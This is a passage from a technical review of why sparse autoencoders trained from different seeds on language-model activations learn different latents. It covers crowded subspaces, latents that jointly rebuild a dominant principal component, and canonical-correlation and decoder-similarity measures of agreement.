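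The generic features reappear almost perfectly, and the learned latents point almost exactly along them. The planar features have a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, and their learned latents correspond poorly to the true directions. But the latents learned for the plane have a lower effective rank than the generic ones, and the subspaces they span overlap clearly more across seeds than random subspaces do. The same pattern holds for subspaces of other dimensions and for different numbers of features per activation.

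The planar features are hard to separate when they occur together, because many different pairs of latents in the plane could produce the same sum. Reconstruction error alone therefore does little to favor the true pair. If each activation's eight features are drawn uniformly at random, about half of the activations contain two or more planar features.

The rate of 0.25 is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how latents are matched. Two directions chosen at random in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about 25% of the time. If each planar latent has a single designated counterpart in the other run, free rotation within the plane would therefore produce a rate of about 0.25. But the main experiment computes the reappearance rate using the best match among all latents in the other run. If that run had 20 latents scattered at random around the plane, at least one would be close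 enough over 99% of the time. A rate of 0.25 would then mean that few of the learned latents lie in the plane, or that most of them point substantially out of it, so the runs would differ by more than a change of basis.

Gerasimov and colleagues also test whether the true planar features are still present in the SAE's reconstruction error. They select activations on which exactly one unstable latent fires, take the reconstruction error, and add back that latent's contribution. If the SAE has handled the generic features correctly, the result is one true planar feature plus some noise. They then cluster these vectors with k-means and replace the unstable decoder directions with the cluster averages. This substantially improves alignment with the true planar features and barely changes the generic latents.

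The diagnostic shows that the plane has correct axes, which ordinary training misses. The mismatch is therefore more than a pure change of basis, in which no set of axes would be more correct than another. Explained variance did not improve when Gerasimov and colleagues froze the corrected directions and retrained the encoder, so training does not reward finding them. They present the procedure as a diagnostic rather than a training method because it requires knowing the number of planar features in advance.

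The analogy with the synthetic model is also weaker because GPT-2's unstable latents are less crowded than its stable ones. In the synthetic model, the artificial plane has ten features per dimension, compared with 2.5 generic features per dimension in the full space. In GPT-2, the unstable group has about three latents per effective dimension, while the stable group has more than nine even if it uses all 768 dimensions. Crowding across the whole group therefore cannot explain why the unstable latents are unstable. The analogy could still hold if they lie in many small, crowded subspaces, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not look for those in GPT-2.

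In their limitations section, they say that this evidence supports one concrete mechanism for instability, but doesn't identify every cause or prove that every unstable latent arises this way. That is more cautious than the main text, where they suggest that instability is "primarily driven by seed-dependent mixing within a shared subspace". They also note that the size and membership of the stable and unstable groups depend on the 0.7 and 5% cutoffs, although the main trends hold under reasonable changes to both.

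### Different bases or different samples

Another explanation fits the same measurements about as well. GPT-2's activations may contain far more rare features of a similar kind than the dictionary has room for, and each run may learn a different selection of them. Many unstable latents fire on word fragments, which are numerous enough to supply many such features. If the model represents these features in one part of activation space, every run's selection will lie there.

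This would produce all three geometric results. The effective rank would be lower than for latents in general, a classifier trained on one run would work on another, and one run's leading directions would capture the other run's latents. But each run would lack most of the features found in the other, even though both sets came from the same region, so the latents in one run would not be a redescription of those in the other.

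The explanation requires a large pool of features. If each run selected 1,500 features evenly from a common pool, a reappearance rate of 5% would imply a pool of 30,000. But the effective ranks imply that at least 620 or so latents per run have no match in any of the 95 other runs. For each of these latents to have even a 50% chance of never recurring, its reappearance rate would have to be about 0.7%, which implies a pool of roughly 85,000 features for this group alone. A pool that large isn't absurd for word fragments, particularly if a latent can combine several of them.

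Free rotation in several hundred dimensions would also make recurrence extremely rare, so the low rates don't favour either explanation. The number of distinct latents across many runs might distinguish them. If the latents come from a fixed pool of features, later runs would increasingly repeat directions from earlier ones, whereas if they are arbitrary axes in a region of 450 dimensions, new directions would keep appearing almost indefinitely. Gerasimov and colleagues have 96 trained dictionaries that would allow this comparison, but they did not use them to distinguish the two explanations.

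### The unmatched latents outside the unstable group

With a mean reappearance rate of 0.75, a typical pair of runs leaves about 25% of latents unmatched, or roughly 4,100 out of 16,384. Unstable latents account for at most 1,600 of these. Stable latents, which sometimes go unmatched, can account for about 430 more. The other 2,000 or so have intermediate reappearance rates. At least 60% of the unmatched latents in a typical pair are therefore outside the unstable group. Neither the effective ranks nor the captured-variance curves cover the intermediate latents.

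Basis choice is also a weaker explanation for those latents. If two runs' axes were arbitrary within a region of several hundred dimensions, a latent from one would almost never come within 46 degrees of a latent from the other. If most seeds find a direction, the data must favour it, and a run that lacks it is more likely to have omitted it, split it or merged it with something else than to have used a different basis. The exception is rotation within only two or three dimensions, where close matches are common by chance, as in the synthetic plane.

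The unmatched share is much larger in other experiments. Delisle and Tan found matches for only 46.6% of latents in their GPT-2 SAEs, using the same cosine threshold. Their dictionaries were smaller, with 3,072 latents, and were trained on activations from a neighbouring layer on five million tokens. Their seeds also normally changed the order of the training data as well as the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents were shared on Llama 3 8B, under a stricter criterion. Results for the least stable tenth of one GPT-2 dictionary are weak evidence about runs in which more than half of the latents have no match.

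## What happens when many latents rebuild one dominant direction?

Delisle and Tan found that sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds all rebuild the first principal component (PC1) of language-model activations almost exactly, but each uses a different group of latents. This is the best-understood way for unmatched latents to have something in common. The effect is small, because these latents make up about 1% of a dictionary and are only sure to share one dimension.

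### Why one direction holds most of the variance

A few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values on a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call these values massive activations and define them loosely as magnitudes above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, the median is 0.2, and at most four of some 40,000 values at a layer qualify. They appear in the same few coordinates whatever the input, and in GPT-2 they appear only on the first token. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B ruins its predictions, while setting them to their average values changes almost nothing, so they act as constants that the model's predictions depend on.

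*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to one or two early blocks of the network. The extreme values then persist until a late block cancels them by adding their opposite. PC1's share of the variance follows the same course. In Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan found that it rises from 5% at the input to 93% at layer 3, then falls to 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it stays at around 4% to 5%.

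Very few tokens can produce such a large share. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the amplified first token is nearly the same vector for every input, so these tokens form a tight cluster far from all the others. Variance grows with the square of distance. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data, 1.4% of tokens have very large norms. Suppose these tokens lie 47 times as far out along the dominant direction as the typical length of the part of an activation outside that direction. The variance along the dominant direction is then 0.014 × 0.986 × 47², or about 30, against 1 for all other directions together. That gives PC1 97% of the total, which is the share they measured. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that massive activations compress a model's representations in this way.

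The share therefore depends on how often such tokens occur. Without the first token of each text, PC1's share falls from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but stays at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Delisle and Tan cut their texts at 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common. When they evaluated an existing Pythia 160M SAE, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in 128-token chunks but only 33% in 2,049-token chunks. Their results probably overstate the problem for SAEs trained on long texts.

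### How two runs can rebuild PC1 differently

Delisle and Tan give a construction that shows why the latents need not match. Let v be the unit vector along PC1, and suppose that an activation is av, with a positive. Choose a unit vector u perpendicular to v and an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and give the first run these two latents:

d₊ = cosθ·v + sinθ·u

d₋ = cosθ·v − sinθ·u

If both latents fire with strength a/(2cosθ), the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. The second run can replace u with another unit vector u′, perpendicular to both v and u. It also rebuilds av exactly, but the cosine between any latent in the first pair and any in the second is cos²θ. This is 0.25 at 60 degrees and approaches zero as θ approaches 90 degrees. Negative values of a require two more latents, −d₊ and −d₋. The TopK loss counts only reconstruction error, which is zero for every choice of u and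 θ, so all of these solutions have the same loss.

Each run's pair of latents spans a different plane, so this isn't a pure change of basis. The two planes share only v, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and their overlap is 0.5 whatever θ is. With more latents, the overlap falls close to chance. If each GPT-2 run rebuilt PC1 from 65 latents that spanned PC1 and 64 otherwise random dimensions, the expected overlap would be 0.098, against a chance level of 0.085. Overlap alone would then show almost no agreement between the runs, even though both represent PC1 perfectly.

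The agreement on PC1 also follows from reconstructing the same data. PC1 is so large on massive-activation tokens that both SAEs must reproduce it to keep their errors low. Reproducing PC1 shows that it is in the data, but not that either SAE has divided it into meaningful parts.

### Why removing one of these latents does so much damage

Take d₊ out of the first run's pair. What remains is (a/2)v − (a·tanθ/2)u, so the squared error is

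a²/4 + a²tan²θ/4 = a²/(4cos²θ)

At 60 degrees, removing one latent causes an error of a², the same as removing both. At 75 degrees, the error from removing one is 3.7a², nearly four times the error from removing both. Most of that error lies along u, because nothing cancels the remaining latent's u component. Since a is very large on these tokens, this uncancelled component can be much larger than everything else in the activation.

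Delisle and Tan checked whether this happens in trained SAEs. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss, measured in nats, rose when they set each latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. For the 50 highest-ranked latents in GPT-2, the individual rises add up to 4.83 nats. The total was 0.06 nats when they removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lies along PC1, and 4.71 when they removed only the part outside PC1. Removing only the outside part reproduced 88% to 100% of the full effect in four models, and 71% in Llama 3.1 8B.

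They also measured cancellation directly, by adding up the squared lengths of the latents' separate contributions outside PC1 and dividing by the squared length of the contributions' sum. This ratio is just below 1 for random groups of latents, but ranges from 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B to 457 in Qwen for PC1-aligned groups.

### How often these latents match

For each of ten models, Delisle and Tan sorted the latents of middle-layer TopK SAEs by their squared cosine with PC1. Latents below 0.01 have matches in other seeds at the ordinary rate for the dictionary. In the next range, which starts at 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model, only 0% to 2.6% of latents have a match. Delisle and Tan call the latents in this range tiles, because together they cover PC1, and count 38 to 106 per model. A latent that points nearly along PC1, with a squared cosine of at least 0.6, recurs in every run where one exists,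 but five of the ten dictionaries have none.

Most tiles point largely away from PC1. A squared cosine of 0.01 with PC1 means an angle of 84 degrees. If two tiles each have a squared cosine of 0.3 with PC1, it contributes only 0.3 to the cosine between them. They could reach 0.7 only by also being similar outside PC1, which the construction does not require. For the top 50 latents in GPT-2 and their best counterparts, the mean cosine outside PC1 is 0.165.

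So in models with a dominant PC1, the most important latents are among the least reproducible. The table shows the share of latents that have a match in another seed, for SAEs trained normally and for SAEs trained on activations after Delisle and Tan removed PC1.

| Model | PC1 share of variance | All latents | Top 50 | All latents, PC1 removed | Top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 61.4% | 99.5% |
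| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 44.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 68.0% | 94.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 58.7% | 92.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 61.1% | 95.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 46.5% | 83.0% |
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 62.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 60.6% | 94.5% |

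In the five models with the lowest figures, 4% to 13% of the top 50 latents have a match (the paper's introduction gives 5% to 11%), compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. This seems to be the opposite of Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents matter little, but the result depends heavily on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan left the first token out of the loss used for ranking, the GPT-2 figure rose from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. When they replaced each latent's positive activations with other positive values from the same latent, rather than with zeros, the figure rose to 83% for GPT-2 but only to 27.5% for Pythia 1.4B.

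Tiles also account for little of the disagreement between whole dictionaries. In GPT-2, about 1,580 of the 2,962 live latents have no match in a typical comparison. Only about 65 latents are tiles, equal to 4% of the unmatched count. Removing PC1 barely changes the share of all latents with a match, except in Qwen.

Tiles probably don't explain the unstable group that Gerasimov and colleagues studied either. Doubling the size of the GPT-2 dictionary left the number of tiles at 64, so their larger dictionaries probably had about as many, far fewer than the 1,300 to 1,600 unstable latents. PC1 must also have been less dominant in their data, because their SAEs left 10.8% of the variance unexplained. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance and the SAEs had rebuilt it almost exactly, no more than about 3% would have been unexplained.

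### What happens when training favours one solution

In the construction, an L1 penalty favors a single latent along v over the pair, because the pair needs a total activation of a/cosθ and the single latent needs only a. At 60 degrees, the pair incurs twice the penalty. Delisle and Tan added this penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and trained five seeds at each of four strengths. At the highest strength, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs, which already have an L1 penalty, scored 95% to 100% in every model tested.

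But the penalty did more than replace the tiles with one latent along PC1. The number of GPT-2 latents with a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3 with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and the share of them with a match rose from 3% to 72%. These partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50. Outside PC1, the mean cosine between the top latents and their counterparts rose from 0.165 to 0.831. The construction alone would predict fewer partly aligned latents, so the penalty evidently determines more than how to rebuild an isolated PC1.

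A separate GPT-2 experiment started one latent along PC1 and trained with the ordinary TopK loss. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and 68% of the top 50 had a match. This is good evidence that the initial weights decide whether tiles form. But the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, so tiles may also help reconstruct some of that variance.

In the third intervention, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder and add the component back afterwards. This raised the match rate of the top 50 in every model in the table. In a smaller experiment on Pythia 160M, removing PC1 alone raised the rate from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components never raised it above 90%, so the problem is largely specific to PC1. Excluding latents with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more from the ranking works about as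 well, with 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 having a match. This doesn't change the dictionary, so ordinary training had already found reproducible latents, but the tiles ranked above them.

Removing PC1 also frees capacity for the rest of the activation. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in SAEs on GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen have directions whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. Removing PC1 reduces the error in the rest of the activation by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models.

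The usual reconstruction score hides errors of this kind. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total unexplained = w × (PC1 unexplained) + (1 − w) × (rest unexplained)

The first term is almost zero. In Qwen, where w is 99.9%, the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Two seeds could both score above 99.9% and still differ greatly in what they capture outside PC1, so a comparison of their reconstructions should exclude PC1.

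### Whether the groups share more than PC1

Delisle and Tan measured subspace overlap between seeds for groups of PC1-aligned latents. The last column gives the rescaled overlap.

| Model | Dimensions spanned | Overlap | Chance level | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 70M | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| Pythia 160M | 486 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.19 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
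| Pythia 6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 585 | 0.548 | 0.272 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |

Sharing PC1 itself adds almost nothing in groups this large, so something else must produce most of the excess over chance.

Matched latents are a likely explanation for the overlap, because these groups are much broader than the tiles. The rule includes any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is more than five times the median, a threshold that about 13% of random directions would pass. In GPT-2 it includes 455 latents, of which only about 67 have a squared cosine of 0.01 or more. The other 388 should have matches at the ordinary rate of about 47%, or roughly 180 latents. If each of these matched latents had an exact counterpart in the other run's group and the remaining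 dimensions were random, the expected overlap would be 0.68, which is what Delisle and Tan measured.

In eight of the nine models, all but Qwen, the same estimate exceeds the measured overlap or comes within about 0.02 of it. The estimate is somewhat high, because real matches have cosines below 1 and some counterparts will fall outside the other group. Still, the table gives little reason to think that the unmatched latents in those eight models share a subspace.

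About three quarters of Qwen's 141 latents have a squared cosine of at least 0.01, so most are probably tiles. Matched latents would produce an overlap of only about 0.15, but the measured overlap is 0.358, so Qwen's tiles seem to share directions besides PC1. A plausible reason is that Qwen's massive-activation tokens also vary a lot outside PC1. The SAE's squared error outside PC1 is 18 times as large on those tokens as on ordinary ones, whereas in GPT-2 it is less than half as large. Latents that fire on those tokens would have to cover the same high-variance directions in every run. A null with the same covariance as the activations could show how much of the overlap this explains.

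### Latents that fire on many tokens

Some latents occupy a recognisable subspace because they fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense latents, mainly in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. These latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and many come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to cover both directions along a line.

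One such pair rebuilds most of PC1 at each layer, and other dense latents have little to do with it. That is far fewer latents than the dozens of tiles in GPT-2 or Qwen, but PC1 is also weaker here. The published Gemma SAEs exclude special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, and Delisle and Tan found that excluding these tokens lowers PC1's share in Gemma 2 2B from 77% to 15%.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from SAE training. They took the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents, removed it from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the span of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

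They compared subspaces between layers, not between seeds trained on the same activations. The dense latents' spans are similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22 but differ between the two ranges. The retraining experiment still gives indirect evidence about separate runs. If a second run could have placed its dense latents somewhere else, removing the first run's subspace would not have stopped them from forming. The dense subspace is therefore probably reproducible, at least in the layer they tested, though the experiment doesn't show how closely two runs' spans would agree.

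Individual dense latents may be less reproducible than their subspace. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues raise the possibility that dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, span the model's true dense directions without aligning with them, because they fire together so often that mixtures of those directions reconstruct the activations equally well. Unlike the tiles, this would be a change of basis in several dimensions. Most unmatched latents in a sparse dictionary fire far less often, so sparsity should constrain their basis more.

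## What do canonical-correlation comparisons add?

Canonical correlation can test whether the activations of two runs' unmatched latents are correlated across the same tokens. Subspace overlap only compares the latents' directions, so it can't test this. No published study appears to have used canonical correlation this way. The existing comparisons pair up similar latents first, which leaves out most of the unmatched ones. Comparing the activations of all latents in both runs would not help much either, because much of their agreement is automatic.

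### How the three measures work

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two tables whose rows correspond, with one table per SAE. In a comparison of latent activations, each row is a token and each column is a latent. In a comparison of decoder weights, each row is a latent and each column is a coordinate of its decoder direction, so the researcher must first pair latents from one SAE with latents from the other.

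Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two tables, X and Y, after the mean has been subtracted from every column. It finds the weights a and b that give the combined columns Xa and Yb the highest possible correlation. It then repeats the search among combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller table has no independent columns left. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the usual scores are the mean of these correlations and the mean of their squares.

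The canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the spans of the two tables' columns, so their mean square is a subspace overlap. But these spans lie in a space with one dimension per row, not in activation space. So two groups of latents whose activations are proportional on every token have a canonical correlation of 1 even if their decoder directions are perpendicular.

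CCA can recombine columns freely, so applying any invertible linear map to either table, or adding a constant to a column, leaves the score unchanged. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) argues that this suits neural networks, because a layer's output usually passes through such a map before later use. The argument is weaker for SAE codes, because CCA gives the same score to a sparse code and a dense mixture of the same latents.

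This flexibility also makes CCA useless on small samples. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that no score invariant to invertible linear maps is meaningful when the representations have more dimensions than there are data points, because a linear map can then fit almost any set of representations to any other.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) adds a filter before CCA. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reduces each table to the leading singular directions that hold 99% of its variance, then runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. The paper illustrates the filter's benefit with one network that has 50 useful dimensions and another that has the same 50 plus 150 of noise. Plain CCA gives the same result as it would if the extra 150 were useful, but the filter removes them if their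 variance is small. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling a table leaves SVCCA unchanged. Stretching some columns more than others can change the score, because it changes which directions pass the filter.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between each pair of rows in X and in Y, then correlates the two lists of distances, often by rank. Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling leave the score unchanged, but other linear maps generally don't. Two runs can therefore agree perfectly under CCA and poorly under RSA. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a linear autoencoder, where the decoder can undo any invertible map of the code and the training procedure determines which map a run learns.

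These scores ignore rotations, which is a drawback when both SAEs come from the same model. Randomly rotating one dictionary in activation space would not change any of the scores for paired decoder weights, but its latents would write in the wrong directions.

### Why whole codes agree automatically

Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Let D and D′ hold their decoder directions as columns, and z and z′ be their codes:

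x = b_dec + Dz = b′_dec + D′z′

For any direction w in activation space, combining the first run's latents with weights Dᵀw gives wᵀx up to a constant. Combining the second run's latents with weights D′ᵀw gives the same quantity up to a constant, so the two combinations have a correlation of 1. There are d independent choices of w, so if the activations vary in all d dimensions, at least d canonical correlations must equal 1, whatever the individual latents are.

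Imperfect reconstruction weakens this guarantee only moderately. If each SAE leaves a share ε of the variance along w unexplained, the two reconstructions have a correlation of at least 1 − 2ε along w. At the 10.8% error of the GPT-2 SAEs described earlier, this lower bound would be 0.78. If the two runs' errors were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.89. The error actually differs between directions, so some correlations would be higher and others lower.

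Training methods that reconstruct about equally well can differ widely in how closely their dictionaries agree across seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares five methods on the vision model DINOv2, with about 32 active latents per input. All five explain 93% to 96% of the variance, but the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds ranges from 0.67 to 0.90. The part of the CCA similarity that good reconstruction guarantees would barely distinguish these methods.

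The guarantee doesn't require learned directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs whose weights stay at or near their random initial values, including some with entirely random decoders. These baselines nearly match ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing, which predicts a label from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). Two SAEs with different random decoders would share no learned decoder directions, but their codes would still have high canonical correlations to the extent that both reconstructed x.

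In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the guarantee covers only 768 of 16,384 correlations. The others could be informative, but many of the high ones would come from the stable latents, which make up about half of the dictionary, so the score would largely repeat the match rate. The comparison would also require a lot of text, because with N tokens, unrelated codes have an expected mean squared correlation of about 16,384/N, which is 0.55 for 30,000 tokens.

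### Comparing only what the unmatched latents add

A more useful test would run CCA on only the unmatched latents' contributions, summed for each token in each run. These sums are the vectors called n and n′ earlier.

Canonical correlations could distinguish between the two explanations that the decoder geometry leaves open. If the runs use different bases for the same content, n and n′ should be nearly equal on every token, and the correlations should be high. If the runs have learned different selections of rare features, n and n′ would tend to be large on different tokens, and the correlations would be low.

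CCA alone is too permissive for this because it allows a linear map between n and n′. The squared length of n − n′, divided by the squared length of n, measures their difference without fitting a map. A high canonical correlation with a large difference would mean that the two groups represent the same information in different directions.

Even a good result on both measures would have limited meaning, because both runs reconstruct the same activations, which already forces some agreement between n and n′. The test could show that the two groups of unmatched latents are interchangeable as wholes, but not that either run has divided the remainder into meaningful latents.

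A low score would be ambiguous if the remainder is as small as the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest, because reconstruction error could then obscure the remainder. Li's results from vision models point the same way. Of the 640 latents sampled in each of three settings, 50, 211 and 368 had counterparts in all four other seeds, meaning latents whose removal had nearly the same effect. In nine SAEs across two of the three settings, the latents with counterparts reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. The latents without counterparts therefore probably contribute less than their number suggests.

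*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* comes close to a token-level test because it scores agreement between codes separately from agreement between dictionaries. For the codes, it measures how much the sets of active latents overlap and how far their activations differ. It also recomputes the codes with a separate solver, which helps show whether a disagreement comes from the encoder or the dictionary. But these scores compare latents one by one after matching, so they don't test whether a group of unmatched latents adds up to the same vector.

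### Scores for latents that already have partners

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) apply SVCCA and RSA to decoder weights. They mostly compare SAEs from different language models, so they can't pair latents by decoder cosine. Instead, they run the same text through both models and pair each latent with the one in the other SAE whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

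They then drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs with punctuation, spaces or padding among their top tokens, and pairs whose two latents have no word in common among their top five tokens. In the main results, they also drop pairs when several latents have the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remain. As a baseline, they randomly shuffle the pairing.

For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score is 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score is 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The pairing therefore carries information about how the decoder directions are arranged, but the low RSA score means that distances between latents correlate only weakly across the two models. The filters are designed to remove latents without a good counterpart, so neither score covers them, and two dictionaries could score highly even if most of their latents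 had no match.

Lan and colleagues also compare SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model. On a one-layer model trained on simple stories, two ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents score 0.73. Removing latents that fire on full stops and padding raises the score to 0.94, while random pairings score 0.004. But the mean decoder cosine between counterparts was already 0.9, so there was little disagreement to explain. On Pythia 70M, two seeds at the same layer average only 0.376. Lan and colleagues trained those SAEs on just 100 million tokens, and their filters keep only about 2% to 4% of pairs for SAEs of this kind.

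The random baselines also suggest that the SVCCA scores cover very few dimensions. If N pairs of latents are unrelated, the absolute correlation between one direction from each SAE will average about 0.8/√N. The table compares this value with the scores for groups of latents that respond to related words in Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M.

| Word group | Pairs | SVCCA, paired | SVCCA, random pairing | Expected by chance for one direction |
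|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last two columns are almost identical. CCA over many dimensions would give much higher random scores. With only five directions per SAE, 24 unrelated pairs would have a mean squared correlation of 5/23, or correlations of around 0.45. The published scores therefore probably reflect agreement along about one direction, not across a whole subspace. That could also explain why some of them are fragile. For one pair of layers, removing pairs with repeated partners raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

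### Decoder similarity against random dictionaries

Reconstruction can appear to have converged long before two dictionaries agree. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper that also appeared as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, compares each stability score with the score random dictionaries get on the same measure. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent, since one unusual seed affects every pair that includes it.

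For dictionaries the size of those on GPT-2, a random direction's best match has a cosine of about 0.14. For runs with limited compute, the paper reports a mean within 1.5% of the random value. At that mean, fewer than 1% of latents could have a match at 0.7 if the rest were at chance. Such SAEs could still have high canonical correlations between their whole codes, because these correlations depend on reconstruction.

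The paper also compares activations on held-out data, the tokens on which latents fire, and the latents' causal effects, and it uses synthetic data with known features. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but the activation-level and functional measures lagged behind, so latents could have better-aligned directions without yet doing the same job.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a similar delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the mean best cosine between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. On a layer of Pythia 410M, well-trained SAEs of several sizes reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. Some unmatched latents may therefore be undertrained rather than part of an alternative basis. Reinitialising dead latents raised the score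 to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without reinitialisation, so a high score early in training can be an artefact.

### Rotations between models

Two separately trained language models can differ by a rotation of their entire activation space. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. From the second block onward, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always predicting the mean activation would. McCann then ran the same text through both copies and fitted the single rotation that brought their activations closest together. After this correction, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

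The result is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a LessWrong post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann reports a score of 0.94 to 0.98 for random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance. A rotation that lined up only the high-variance directions could therefore restore most of the reconstruction.

Another of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rotations are uniformly random. The mean best cosine between the copies' decoder directions, measured before any correction, is 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should reduce it to below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same initial weights and stayed close to them, in which case we could learn little about the models from the high cosines.

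A rotation between activation spaces can't explain why two SAEs trained on the same model disagree. Both receive exactly the same activations, so there is no difference between spaces to correct. The matched latents also rule it out. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, about half of the latents are stable, and together they span the whole space, so any single rotation that kept them all fixed would keep every other direction fixed too. A change of basis among the unmatched latents must therefore be local, rotating some of them within their own subspace while the matched latents stay fixed.

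## Are unmatched latents splits or combinations of the other run's latents?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether an unmatched latent's decoder direction is a combination of a few latents from another seed. Leask and colleagues found that a few latents from a small SAE can often partly rebuild a latent from a large one, but dictionaries of different sizes can differ for reasons that don't apply to runs that differ only in seed. Li came closest to testing this across seeds, but the test was so strict that many genuine combinations would fail it.

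### Testing for sparse recombination

Because the other run's latents span the whole space, "linear recombination" has content only when a few latents are enough. The natural test takes an unmatched direction y from one run, chooses k latents from the other and fits their weights c₁ to c_k:

captured share = 1 − ‖y − (c₁d′₁ + … + c_k d′_k)‖²

Trying every set of four latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ fits, so a practical test has to choose them greedily. Matching pursuit, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds into an SAE's encoder, picks the direction with the highest projection onto the vector, subtracts that projection and repeats this on the remainder. Orthogonal matching pursuit also keeps the remainder perpendicular to every direction chosen so far.

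The chance level is how much of a random vector a set of random directions can capture. For F random directions in d dimensions, the usual estimate of the vector's highest cosine with any one of them is √(2 ln F/d), which is 0.16 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. This estimate is slightly high at this size. The expected value is about 0.14, so the best single direction captures about 2% of the vector's squared length. By a similar calculation, four greedily chosen directions capture roughly 8% and eight capture roughly 15%. By comparison, a single match at the 0.7 cosine threshold captures 49%.

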